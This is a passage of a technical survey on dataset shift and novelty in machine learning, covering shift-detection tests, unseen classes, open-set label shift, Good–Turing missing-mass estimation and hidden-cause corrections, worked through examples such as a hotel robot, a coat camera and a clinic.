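The change from 50/50 to 70/30 gives a total of 0.08, which is all $\mathrm{KL}_Y$ in the right-hand split and almost all $\mathrm{KL}_X$ in the left-hand split. These values reflect that the categories nearly overlap here.

To estimate these quantities, DetectShift pools labelled examples from training and deployment and trains a classifier to predict which set each example came from. The classifier's odds give the ratio of the two distributions, and the average logarithm of that ratio over deployment examples estimates the divergence. The conditional terms follow by subtraction. To test significance, DetectShift shuffles the examples' dataset tags many times and checks how often the shuffled data produce a divergence as large. To test $P(y \mid x)$, it instead draws artificial labels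 from an estimate of that distribution, so it controls false alarms only approximately in that test.

In Boult and colleagues' terms, each of these tests is a dissimilarity function with a threshold. But the threshold is based on how much difference chance could produce, rather than on how much the task can tolerate, as their framework requires. With enough data, a test will flag a change too small to matter.

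Maia Polo and colleagues tried DetectShift on two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS. They trained on MNIST and mixed a growing share of USPS images into the deployment data. The tests detected changes in $P(x)$, $P(x \mid y)$ and the joint distribution, but no evident change in $P(y)$ or $P(y \mid x)$. Maia Polo and colleagues concluded that adapting to the change in inputs should be enough, and importance weighting improved a logistic regression. Under the causal definitions of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, this would have to be called concept shift, because a digit's identity presumably causes its shape on the page. They offer no repair for concept shift, but the repair for covariate shift worked anyway because it requires a stable $P(y \mid x)$, whatever the direction of causation.

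They also applied the tests to the monthly credit records of Brazilian consumers from August 2019 to May 2020, where the label was whether a consumer paid a debt late in the following three months. The input distribution drifted from the start. From February 2020, when the labels began to cover the pandemic, a larger share of the total shift came from $P(y)$ and $P(y \mid x)$. They suspect that relief measures by banks, such as longer payment periods, changed who paid late. The novelty verdict would have been "novel" in both periods, so a lender could not have learned from it that its model of late payment had started to go out of date.

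More recent papers state the assumptions their tests need. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats detecting covariate shift as comparing two sets of patient data, and notes that such tests assume that the relation between patient data and outcome has not changed. In *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026), the same anomaly is evidence of a change in $P(y)$ if $P(x \mid y)$ is assumed fixed, and of a change in $P(y \mid x)$ if $P(x)$ is assumed fixed.

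*WATCH* (2025) also tests the covariate shift assumption itself. It reweights past data for the estimated change in inputs, then checks whether new labelled cases look extreme by comparison. If they do, either $P(y \mid x)$ has changed or the weights are wrong, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

Label noise also limits how well a change in $P(y \mid x)$ can be estimated. In a simulation in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, the inputs had the same distribution in both domains, and the expected value of every numerical label rose by exactly 1.0. With 10,000 examples from each domain, the estimate of the change stayed close to 1.0 while the standard deviation of the noise was at most half the change. When the noise was far larger than the change, the change was hard to identify even with labels from both domains.

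## A class that was absent from the training data

Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot that greets guests in a hotel lobby. Its classes are the guests it has learned to recognise, so it can greet John by name. When a stranger comes in, the robot should detect that he matches none of its classes, ask his name and take some pictures. "David" then becomes a class with those pictures as its training data, so he is no longer new on his next visit. This differs from the toy problems with two clusters, where both classes occurred in training.

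### Three categories and a new guest

The claim that the three shift categories omit new classes depends on a condition that Liu and colleagues state before their definitions. They require every label, in training and in testing, to belong to $Y_{tr}$, the set of labels in the training data, so David cannot appear in any of the distributions.

The general definition of dataset shift has no such restriction. Let the label set contain everyone who might ever stay at the hotel. Then $P_{tr}(y=\text{David})$ is zero and $P_{tst}(y=\text{David})$ is positive, so the two joint distributions differ, which is a dataset shift. The word "explicitly" in their claim is therefore well chosen. The general definition covers David, but he is much harder to fit into one of the named categories.

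Prior probability shift requires $P(x \mid y)$ to stay the same for every class. For David, the training version of this distribution is zero divided by zero. Even if the requirement applied only to classes that occur in both settings, the usual prior-correction formula would still fail. It multiplies each class's old probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, which for David means multiplying zero by a fraction whose denominator is zero. The robot also has no information about David's appearance.

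Covariate shift requires $P(y \mid x)$ to stay the same. If David resembles John from some angles, then some images that were certain to show John might now show David, so $P(y \mid x)$ has changed. If David resembles nobody, his images lie outside the support of the training distribution, where $P_{tr}(y \mid x)$ is undefined. One can still call this covariate shift by arguing that the rule linking faces to names would always have given this face the name David, but importance weighting then fails, as it does for loan applicants whom the lender always rejects. Suppose a fifth of the people in the lobby are now new guests with unmistakable faces. The weights on the old examples average 0.8 instead of 1, and a robot that recognises every old guest has an estimated error of zero but a true error of 20%.

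Concept shift fits one kind of new class quite well. Suppose a mail provider adds a "newsletters" folder and the same messages keep arriving. $P(x)$ stays the same, $P(y \mid x)$ changes for some messages, and a label appears that was not in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* similarly describes concept shift as a change in the definition of a label when new knowledge becomes available. David's case is different because his face and his name are both new. It belongs with the remaining shifts, in which both $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ change.

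### The tiger and the label set

In another example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier has an "animal" class whose training pictures show only dogs and chickens, and it is then given a photograph of a tiger. If the developers add the tiger to "animal", this is covariate shift with a novel instance of a known class. The same photograph would have belonged to a new class if the labels had been "dog" and "chicken".

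If the classifier's two classes are "animal" and "vehicle", the probability of "animal" is 1 for pictures of dogs, chickens and tigers alike, so only $P(x)$ changes when tigers appear. If each species has its own label, $P(y)$ changes too, and the tiger class is absent from the training data. The kind of shift depends only on the label set, since the pictures are the same in both cases.

The same ambiguity affects real datasets. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that the image collection ImageNet-21K has labels such as "beach" and "snow", which might be backgrounds in other datasets. A photograph of a dog in snow can therefore show a familiar class against a new background or contain a new class, depending on which dataset's labels one uses.

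Corfield's *Projection and Projectability*, a philosophical chapter in the 2009 book on dataset shift, makes a similar point about inputs. Suppose the top left pixel of a digit image is dark in 80% of the training data and 20% of the test data, but has no bearing on which digit the image shows. There is a shift if the pixel counts as an input, but there may be none if it is left out. Labels can be merged in the same way. Putting dogs, chickens and tigers into "animal" removes the new class. Putting everything into "thing" would remove every possible new class, but the classifier would have nothing left to distinguish. Corfield notes the equivalent problem for inputs, where mapping every input to a single point removes all shift.

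He also describes a traveller in an African rainforest who sees an animal with strange fur and unfamiliar proportions suckling its young. The traveller can already predict a great deal about its anatomy, physiology and genetics. The animal may belong to a new species, but the traveller recognises it as a mammal and can use knowledge of zoology to judge which predictions carry over.

In novelty theory, the function $\mathcal{D}_w$ compares world states rather than labels, so a tiger can be far from every recorded dog and chicken even if they all share one label. But dissimilarity depends on the task. Giving a tiger and a large dog a dissimilarity of zero is reasonable if the task is to brake for animals, but not if it is to feed strays by hand. The framework can capture a difference within a known class only after someone has decided how much that difference matters.

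Liu and colleagues use their own novelty score, which compares the agent's internal representation of an input with its representations of the training examples of each class and takes the smallest value. Novelty in this sense is specific to an agent. David stays novel to the robot until it has learned to recognise him, but he stops being a world novelty after his first visit.

In *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems*, Mazumder and Liu (2022) present a later version of the framework. They separate absolute novelty, where the agent has never seen the object before, from contextual novelty, where the object $x$ and the setting $Q$ are both familiar but $P(x \mid Q)$ is very low. An example of contextual novelty is John appearing behind the reception desk in a staff uniform. Mazumder and Liu say the book does not deal with covariate, prior probability or concept shift, although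 they define contextual novelty by a conditional probability.

### Semantic shift

Research on distributions now covers new classes under the name *out-of-distribution detection*, the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017, after researchers had noticed that deep networks often classify inputs from unfamiliar classes with great confidence. *Novel Class Discovery* (Troisemaine, Lemaire and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier trained only on parrots and cats, which would label a tiger as one or the other.

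Yang and colleagues divide distribution shift into two types. Under covariate shift, the label set stays the same, and developers usually want the classifier to keep working. Under *semantic shift*, the label set may differ, and the classifier should make no prediction for an input from a new class. Open-set recognition requires both behaviors. In this division, the type of shift determines what a classifier should do, whereas the general definition of dataset shift does not specify this.

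However, their formula for the open-set case, $P(Y) \neq P'(Y)$, is too broad. It also holds when the shares of two known classes change from 50/50 to 70/30, which gives the classifier no reason to reject anything. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) has the same problem. It describes pure semantic shift as an encounter with new categories but defines its detection as flagging any change in the distribution of semantic labels. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead defines semantic shift as the appearance of classes not seen during training. A formula for that definition needs a condition on supports, namely that some label has $P_{tst}(y) > 0$ and $P_{tr}(y) = 0$.

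Some papers use "semantic shift" differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses it for a changed relationship between inputs and targets, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues would call concept shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* uses "semantic shift" as a heading for both label shift and concept shift.

### How common is the new class?

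In *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) study the case where one new class may appear after training. Their example is the arrival of COVID-19. A hospital that suspects a new disease will want to know how many of its patients have it. They assume that known diseases can become more or less common but look the same as before, so $P(x \mid y)$ is constant for every known class. With no new class, the problem reduces to ordinary label shift.

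To illustrate the estimation with the dogs, chickens and tiger, suppose a camera records only an animal's coat, and one dog in ten is brindled, which makes it look striped. The shares of dogs, chickens and tigers are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in training, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in deployment.

| | Feathers | Plain fur | Striped fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chickens | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tigers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
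| All training photographs | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| All deployment photographs | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The developers know every row except the one for tigers, and they do not know the deployment shares. Feathers come only from chickens, so chickens make up 0.4/1 = 40% of the animals. Plain fur comes only from dogs, so dogs make up 0.36/0.9 = 40%. The new class accounts for the remaining 20%. Garg and colleagues then obtain its appearance by subtraction:

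$$P_{tst}(x \mid \text{new}) = \frac{P_{tst}(x) - \sum_{j} P_{tst}(y=j)\,P_{tr}(x \mid y=j)}{P_{tst}(y=\text{new})}$$

For striped fur, this gives (0.24 − 0.04)/0.2 = 1, so all members of the new class are striped. By Bayes' theorem, a striped animal now belongs to the new class with probability 0.2/0.24, or about 0.83. A classifier trained on the old data would label every striped animal a dog. Importance weighting would reinforce this mistake. Striped photographs occur in the training data, so their weight is defined. It is 0.24/0.05 = 4.8, which makes brindled dogs count nearly five times as much.

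The calculation assumed that the new animals never have feathers or plain fur. Garg and colleagues call the general condition *strong positivity*. It requires each known class to have some inputs that neither the new class nor any other known class produces. Their alternative condition, *separability*, requires the new class to share no inputs with the known classes, whose distributions must also be linearly independent. Either condition is enough to determine the shares. The brindled dogs violate separability, but the example satisfies strong positivity. A weaker condition is necessary for identification but not sufficient. It requires only some region where the new class never occurs and the known classes' distributions are linearly independent. Two different regions can satisfy this condition and give different sets of shares.

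Without such a condition, the data don't determine the class shares. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to construct other shares that fit the same data. The method multiplies the share of every known class by the same number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 and moves the remainder into the new class. With $\rho = 0.5$, dogs and chickens each fall to 20% and the new class rises to 60%, of which a third look exactly like dogs, a third exactly like chickens and a third like tigers. The deployment photographs stay the same. In this example, 20% is the smallest share of new animals that fits the data, because more than 40% chickens would mean more feathers than the camera recorded. Strong positivity in effect selects that smallest share.

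Some methods avoid the ambiguity by assuming the shares are known, but wrong values can make classification much worse. Others assume *irreducibility*, which means that no class is a mixture of the other classes and something else. This rules out the 60% solution, where the new class consists partly of dog and chicken look-alikes.

Liu, Liu and colleagues object that common distributions such as the Gaussian violate separability conditions, since a Gaussian class has positive density everywhere and leaves no region free of it. Their own solution allows the classes to overlap. It assumes that every class, including the new one, has a density of the form

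$$f_k(x) = f_0(x)\,e^{\alpha_k + \beta_k^{\top}\phi(x)}$$

where $f_0$ is the unknown density of one known class and $\phi$ is a function that the statistician chooses beforehand. For Gaussian classes with equal variance, $\phi(x) = x$ is sufficient. A mixture of look-alikes does not generally have this form, so the data can determine the shares, and the method gives confidence intervals for them. However, the assumption also restricts the shape of a class that nobody has observed. For a new variant of a known disease it may be plausible, but for something completely unfamiliar there is little to support it.

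All these results also hold only if the known classes look the same as in training. If their appearance can change, the camera's photographs could show no tigers, just 40% chickens and 60% dogs, with 40% of the dogs now having brindled coats. Plain fur would then make up 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the photographs and striped fur 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, the same as before.

In *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) study the harder case in which a new class appears while the known classes also change. A hospital might face this when it looks for new tumour types on tissue slides from another region. They prove that strong positivity is no longer enough in this case. For any algorithm, there are distributions that satisfy strong positivity and that some classifier could label without error, but on which the algorithm's expected error is at least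 one half. Their own guarantees require that the new class be separable from the known ones and that the known classes produce only inputs that could already occur in training.

Under these assumptions, any input outside the training support must belong to the new class. The state-level reading of novelty theory gives nearly the same rule. If training inputs keep arriving from a fixed distribution, the experience record eventually fills the support, and a state is novel only if it lies more than $\delta$ from that support. The two approaches then differ mainly because real records are finite.

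### A new class without any shift

Suppose a class has probability 0.001, in training and in deployment. The chance that it is missing from 1,000 independent training examples is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

More than a third of such training sets therefore contain no examples of the class, so the classifier cannot identify it when it appears. If the dissimilarity function separates the classes, the first appearance is a world novelty without any shift, like the strange message that reached the spam filter.

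One rare class makes little difference, but many can. Suppose half of all inputs come from a few common classes and the other half from 500 rare ones, each with probability 0.001. On average, about 184 of the rare classes are missing from 1,000 training examples, and 18.4% of deployment inputs belong to them. This percentage is nearly the share of tigers in the coat example, although here the distribution has not changed.

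Statisticians call the total probability of the unseen classes the *missing mass*. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces its estimation to the work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, and mentions a current use in predicting how many undiscovered genetic variants new samples will contain. The obvious way to estimate class probabilities is to divide each class's count by the sample size. But this distributes all the probability among the classes already seen, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out. The *Good–Turing estimate* uses the number of classes that appear exactly once:

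$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{\text{number of classes seen exactly once}}{n}$$

This works because an example that is the only one of its class would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The fraction of such examples in the sample therefore shows how often an observation would have been new in this sense. With 500 rare classes, about 184 appear exactly once in 1,000 examples, so the estimate is 18.4%, which matches the true average.

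*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error between 0.6080/$n$ and 0.6179/$n$, so the typical error with 1,000 examples is at most about 2.5 percentage points. The missing mass itself varies little from sample to sample. It exceeds its average by ten percentage points or more in fewer than one in 20,000 samples of 1,000 examples, according to a bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which uses the estimate in a theory of false statements by language models.

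The relative errors can be large. If only one class is rare and it is missing from the training data, the estimate may be zero when the true value is 0.001. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator can achieve relative accuracy for every distribution.

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) develops Good–Turing tests of whether a single new case has a label not yet seen in the data. One version uses only the label counts, and another also uses the new input's features.

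The Good–Turing argument can be extended from classes to the definition of world novelty. With continuous measurements, hardly any two observations are identical, so every observation counts as a class seen once, and the estimated probability that the next observation is new is 100%. The dissimilarity function and the threshold $\delta$ solve this problem, because an analyst can remove each recorded state in turn and check whether any other recorded state lies within $\delta$ of it. If the states are independent draws from one distribution, the fraction with no such neighbour estimates how often novel states will appear without any shift. In the toy problems with two clusters, about two in 10,000 fresh training inputs were novel, and an analyst could have estimated that rate from the record alone.

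Comparing the observed rate of novel states with the estimate separates two sources of novelty. When the two are close, finite experience is enough to explain the novel states. With 500 training examples each of dogs and chickens, no class appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero and a 20% share of new animals must have another explanation. Finite experience therefore accounts for only part of the novelty that the theory describes. Sensor glitches and the agent's own failure to recognise a state would also remain however much experience it had. But the definition of world novelty does not distinguish the first example of an old, rare class from the first example of a class that has just come into existence. Telling them apart requires an assumption about distributions.

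### One distribution or two

Corfield asks what it means to say that training and test data come from different distributions. The phrase seems to presuppose a fairly stable random process, such as a coin-tossing device whose settings stay fixed while it produces a sample. Corfield recalls Peter Grünwald's question of whether Tolstoy's writings come from a probability distribution. A statistician can model *War and Peace* as a process in which each step depends on the two before it, find that using the previous three works better, and stop there because using four adds little. This does not show that the novel has a true distribution for the model to approach.

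Suppose a class is missing from 1,000 training examples and then appears in deployment. Its probability may have been 0.001 all along, or it may have risen from zero to 0.001 after training. The chance of its being absent from the training data is 0.37 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the absence favours a shift by a factor of only about 2.7, which is weak evidence. If the class's probability in deployment is instead 0.2, the chance of missing it in training without a shift is about $10^{-97}$, which leaves no serious doubt that a shift occurred.

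Whether the first sighting of a rare class counts as a shift depends mostly on outside knowledge. A wildlife camera's first photograph of a tiger would look the same in a forest with a small tiger population as on a farm near a zoo. In the forest, the training data probably covered too short a period to include a tiger. On the farm, the tiger is more likely to have escaped from the zoo, which would be a shift.

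The statistician Bruno de Finetti held that probabilities describe our beliefs, so for him the question would not be about the world. Corfield explains how de Finetti could still have recognised dataset shift. He would call a sequence *exchangeable* if its order made no difference to the probabilities he assigned. In a case of shift, he might treat the training data as exchangeable and the test data as exchangeable, but not the two together. On this account, the forest and the farm differ in whether the observer is willing to treat both samples as one exchangeable sequence. An observer who does will see the first tiger as a rare event, and one who keeps the samples apart will see a shift.

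### Closed worlds and fixed spaces

The general definition covered David because its label set contained everyone who might ever stay at the hotel. Nobody can write down such a list in advance. Boult and colleagues raise a related objection to constructive theories of novelty, which generate new worlds from existing ones, and cite Pat Langley's *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (2020) as an example. They argue that such a theory must be incomplete, because defined worlds and an enumerable set of transformations between them form a closed world.

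The argument is correct about what a generator can produce, but it seems to use "closed" in two senses. In open-set recognition, a world is closed to a classifier if every class in deployment also appeared in training. A generator's world is closed in the sense that its rules determine what it can produce, but that may still be far more than an agent has encountered. In the SAIL-ON programme, the evaluators themselves changed the rules and objects of Monopoly, and the changes were still new to the agents.

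It is also unclear how much the incompleteness matters. "Enumerable" means that the transformations can be listed, even if the list never ends. Suppose each transformation adds some fraction to one coordinate of the world state. Starting from a single state, these transformations never reach most of the points in $\mathbb{R}^{d'}$, so the theory is incomplete, as argued, but they come arbitrarily close to every point. If dissimilarity is ordinary distance and the threshold is $\delta$, every possible state lies within $\delta$ of one that the theory can generate, and the two count as the same for the task under the framework. For digital images, a complete list is possible in principle, because only finitely many images exist with a fixed number of pixels and colours.

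The framework's own world space is open to much the same objection, because the dissimilarity functions apply only to states in that space. Suppose the theorist describes the hotel lobby by numbers for faces, luggage and movement. A gas leak is new and dangerous, but it changes none of those numbers, so it does not make the lobby's state dissimilar to any on record and cannot be a world novelty. The theorist can add a coordinate for gas afterwards, but this is no easier than adding a transformation to a constructive theory.

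Boult and colleagues say that one obtains a theory of novelty by specifying the spaces and functions, so leaving the world space unspecified would leave the theory unfinished. This counts against the reply that the world space can stand for reality as a whole and that an implicit definition does not require anyone to list its contents, although a working test for unfamiliar photographs can catch an animal that nobody imagined beforehand. Boult and colleagues do warn against fixing in advance what matters to a task, because novel states may affect the task unpredictably. They also allow the world to change in ways that break even an oracle's assumptions, but this concerns which state comes next, not which states the space can describe.

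*A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020), from Boult's research group, defines the world less rigidly, as the union of the classes known and unknown at each time step. The world can therefore grow, and an unknown class can become a known one. The paper's open-set recogniser assigns each input a probability for every known class and for a single reject class, much as a probability model can reserve one outcome for anything not on its list. The reject class needs no description of what might fall into it, but it does depend on those inputs looking different from the known classes. In the coat example, a tiger gives the camera exactly the same reading as a brindled dog, so the recogniser cannot tell them apart.

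## A changed sensor and a hidden cause

When a tiger walks past the coat camera, something new appears in the world but the data contains nothing new. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a security camera has filmed the same empty corridor for a month, and then a transmission glitch turns one frame into coloured blocks. That frame is unlike every earlier one, although the corridor has not changed.

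In the framework of Boult and colleagues, the tiger is an *imperceptible novelty*, a novel world state that produces a familiar observation. The glitch is a *faux novelty*, because the world state is familiar and only the observation is new. Faux novelty also includes cases in which the world state and the observation are both familiar and only the agent reports something new.

### An operator that changes over time

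The glitch counts as an observation novelty only because the frames on record came through an earlier version of the perceptual operator. The published formula does not show this, since it compares two world states and has no time index on the operator. If the corridor on record and the corridor now both passed through today's faulty connection, both would come out as coloured blocks and their dissimilarity would be zero. With $\mathcal{P}_i$ for the operator at time $i$ and $d$ for a dissimilarity between two observations, the condition that Boult and colleagues describe in words is

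$$\min_{i}\, d\big(\mathcal{P}_i(w_i),\, \mathcal{P}_t(\check{w})\big) > \delta_o$$

Under this version, a fault can stop being novel. If a broken connection keeps sending the same blocks, only the first such frame is an observation novelty, but if the pattern is different each time, every frame may be one.

The theorist also has to decide what belongs to the world and what belongs to the operator. The camera's cable is part of the operator, but a smudge on the lens could belong to either. If the world state has a coordinate for the condition of the lens, a smudge can be a world novelty. Otherwise it belongs to the operator and can only cause a faux novelty.

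### The same cases as distributions

To describe these cases with distributions, we need a *latent variable*, one that influences the data but does not appear in them. Let it be the world state $w$, with distribution $P(w)$. The sensor turns $w$ into an input with probability $P(x \mid w)$, and the label depends on $w$ through $P(y \mid w)$. A noise-free sensor gives probability one to a single reading. If $x$ and $y$ are independent once $w$ is fixed, then

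$$P(x,y) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,P(x \mid w)\,P(y \mid w)$$

A permanently damaged camera changes $P(x \mid w)$, and the arrival of tigers changes $P(w)$. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) shows this difference by adding a square "shift variable" to the causal diagram. The variable stands for the setting and has arrows to whatever varies between settings. The arrow would lead to $x$ for the damaged camera and to $w$ for the tigers.

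With a fixed sensor, a change in the world's distribution is imperceptible when it leaves the distribution of inputs the same. This requires, for every $x$,

$$\sum_{w} \big[P_{tst}(w) - P_{tr}(w)\big]\,P(x \mid w) = 0$$

If the sensor is noise-free, an imperceptible change can move probability only between states that give the same reading. Suppose tigers replace the brindled dogs one for one. The mix of coats in the photographs stays the same, but the striped animals are now tigers instead of dogs. $P(x)$ is constant and $P(y \mid x)$ has changed, which is the usual formula for concept shift. (Under the causal definitions, where species determines coat, it is one of the remaining shifts, because $P(y)$ and $P(x \mid y)$ both change.) An imperceptible change counts as dataset shift only if the labels distinguish the states involved. If the labels were only "bird" and "mammal", the joint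 distribution of inputs and labels would stay the same and there would be no dataset shift.

A noisy sensor can hide a change between states even when the distribution of its readings differs from state to state. For example, a gauge might always read "low" in state A and "high" in state B, but read either with equal probability in state C. If the world goes from an even mix of A and B to C alone, independent readings are still half low and half high. State C may never have occurred before, but both of its readings have, so neither reading shows that the state is new.

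The state-level reading requires less than this, since a new state is imperceptible whenever its observation is close enough to a recorded one, however often that observation occurs. In the earlier version of the coat example, the tigers raised the share of striped photographs from 5% to 24%. Each of those tigers is imperceptible on this reading, but counting the striped photographs would show that something had changed.

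### The data-processing inequality

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which DetectShift splits between inputs and labels, splits in the same way between world states and inputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{W,X} = \mathrm{KL}_{W} + \mathrm{KL}_{X \mid W} = \mathrm{KL}_{X} + \mathrm{KL}_{W \mid X}$$

No term is negative. The term $\mathrm{KL}_{X \mid W}$ compares the old sensor with the new one, so it is zero if the sensor has not changed. As long as the divergences are finite, this leaves

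$$\mathrm{KL}_{X} = \mathrm{KL}_{W} - \mathrm{KL}_{W \mid X} \le \mathrm{KL}_{W}$$

This is a form of the *data-processing inequality*. Two distributions cannot become easier to tell apart by passing through the same channel. If the world's distribution has not changed, $\mathrm{KL}_W$ is zero, so $\mathrm{KL}_X$ must be zero too. With a fixed sensor, then, a shift in the observations implies a shift in the world. This also follows without the inequality, because $P(w)$ and $P(x \mid w)$ together determine $P(x)$, but the inequality lets us measure how much of the change is missing from the observations. That amount is $\mathrm{KL}_{W \mid X}$, and a change is imperceptible when it equals the whole change.

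So on the distribution-level reading, with any divergence of this kind, an observation can be novel in an unchanged world only if the sensor has changed. The state-level reading allows two other explanations. One is a rare draw of noise. If a connection has always scrambled one frame in 10,000, a month's sample of 1,000 frames has about a 90% chance of containing no scrambled frames. If it contains none, the next scrambled frame is a faux novelty, and neither the world nor the sensor has changed, much as with the rare class missing from a training set.

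The other explanation for a faux novelty is that the two dissimilarity functions do not match. Suppose somebody repaints the corridor. If the task is to detect intruders, $\mathcal{D}_w$ may ignore paint, while $\mathcal{D}_o$ compares pixels and is therefore large. With a fixed, noise-free sensor, faux novelty cannot occur if $\mathcal{D}_o$ never exceeds $\mathcal{D}_w$ and $\delta_o$ is at least as large as $\delta_w$, because any state within $\delta_w$ of the record then has an observation within $\delta_o$ of it. The framework imposes neither condition, so someone who sees a faux novelty should check the functions before attributing it to the camera. Neither explanation covers an agent that raises an alarm at a familiar observation, which can happen without any change outside the agent.

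### A clinic without a strain test

A clinic wants to predict whether an infection will persist after a course of antibiotics ($y=1$). It records each patient's age, $x$, but it does not test whether the bacteria are resistant ($u=1$) or ordinary ($u=0$). Ordinary infections persist with probability 0.1 and resistant ones with probability 0.9. To keep the arithmetic short, let age have no connection with resistance or with the outcome. Resistant strains cause 20% of infections in the training year and 60% later on. For a patient of any age,

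$$P_{tr}(y=1 \mid x) = 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$$

$$P_{tst}(y=1 \mid x) = 0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.58$$

A laboratory that tests for resistance has the inputs $(x,u)$. Their distribution has changed but $P(y \mid x,u)$ has not, so the laboratory is dealing with covariate shift. The clinic sees worse outcomes in patients of the same ages, so the clinic is dealing with concept shift. Each description is correct for the variables that party has.

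The laboratory can predict persistence for resistant infections and recovery for the rest, and it is wrong 10% of the time in both years. The clinic's best rule in the training year is to predict recovery for everyone, which is wrong for 26% of patients. If it keeps that rule, its error rises to 58%. With new labels, it would predict persistence for everyone and lower its error to 42%, but only a strain test could lower it to 10%.

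The divergence is 0.38 for strains, zero for ages and 0.23 for outcomes. The outcomes are a noisy reading of the strain, so the inequality applies to them as well. Under the state-level reading, there is no world novelty here if the world state consists only of a patient's age and strain, because the clinic has already seen resistant infections in patients of every age. The change would be a world novelty only if the world state also included the share of resistant strains, or if resistance was absent from the training year.

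### Source component shift

Amos Storkey described this situation in the first chapter of the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. In *source component shift*, the data come from several sources with different characteristics, and the proportions of the sources change. His examples include a product made in several factories and the traffic on a university network, which varies over the year as different groups of students come and go. Storkey thought this might be the most common form of dataset shift.

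The clinic is an instance of what he calls mixture component shift, where each example comes from one source that nobody recorded. He describes it as prior probability shift extended from the labels to a latent variable. In a second variant, mixing component shift, each observation is an average over a changing population, as when a district's vote might average over the occupations of its voters. In a third, factor component shift, several influences act on every example and their strengths change.

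Storkey also developed a correction for when one of two sources is present in training but absent in deployment. The method estimates how likely each training example is to have come from each source. When it fits the model for the remaining source, it treats examples that probably came from the other as noisier. He observes that modelling the shift matters less when the sources are easier to tell apart by their inputs, because each region of the input space then belongs to one source.

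That observation explains why the clinic's position was so bad, since age was unrelated to the strain. Suppose the clinic also records fever, now denoted $x$, which accompanies 80% of resistant infections and 20% of ordinary ones and is independent of the outcome given the strain. As resistance spreads, the share of patients with fever rises from 32% to 56%, and the share of feverish patients whose infection persists rises from 50% to 79%. Fever also becomes more common among patients whose infection persists, from 62% to 76%. $P(x)$, $P(y)$, $P(y \mid x)$ and $P(x \mid y)$ have all changed, although the only underlying change is in the share of infections that are resistant.

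In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) show that this is expected when a hidden variable $u$ influences both inputs and labels. The distribution $P(x,y \mid u)$ stays the same, but data that lack $u$ don't reveal this. They illustrate the danger with a regression in which $y$ rises with $x$ within every environment, but a model fitted to the pooled data predicts that $y$ falls as $x$ rises. Several methods designed to generalise across environments made a similar mistake. Adding the average and spread of $x$ in each environment as inputs corrected the direction, and adding an input that carried information about the hidden variable helped further. Reddy and colleagues use this to explain why, in a benchmark of 16 real tabular datasets, models did better with all available inputs than with only those that cause the outcome.

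### A correction for the hidden cause

Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, consider a prediction model that moves from one hospital to another with a different mix of patients. They assume that the shares of the hidden groups change and that everything within a group stays the same. The correct prediction in deployment is then

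$$P_{tst}(y \mid x) \propto \sum_{u} P_{tr}(y \mid x,u)\,P_{tr}(u \mid x)\,\frac{P_{tst}(u)}{P_{tr}(u)}$$

It has the same structure as the prior-correction formula, with the hidden group in place of the label. If the clinic tested for resistance in the training year and then stopped, it can estimate the new share $q$ of resistant infections from fever alone by solving $0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.56$, which gives $q = 0.6$. The following table compares the resulting predictions with those from the two standard assumptions.

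| Probability that the infection persists | Fever | No fever |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, on the assumption of covariate shift | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Corrected on the assumption of prior probability shift | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Corrected for the change in strains (true values) | 0.79 | 0.32 |

The second row overshoots because it takes the fever rates among persistent and cured infections to be constant. To explain the rise in fever, it then has to assume that 86% of infections persist, when the true figure is 58%. For patients without fever, this correction is worse than none. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also give the error of the old model:

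$$P_{tr}(y \mid x) - P_{tst}(y \mid x) = \sum_{u} P(y \mid x,u)\,\big[P_{tr}(u \mid x) - P_{tst}(u \mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is zero if the input determines the group, which is Storkey's point in algebraic form. It is also zero if the group makes no difference to the label once the input is known.

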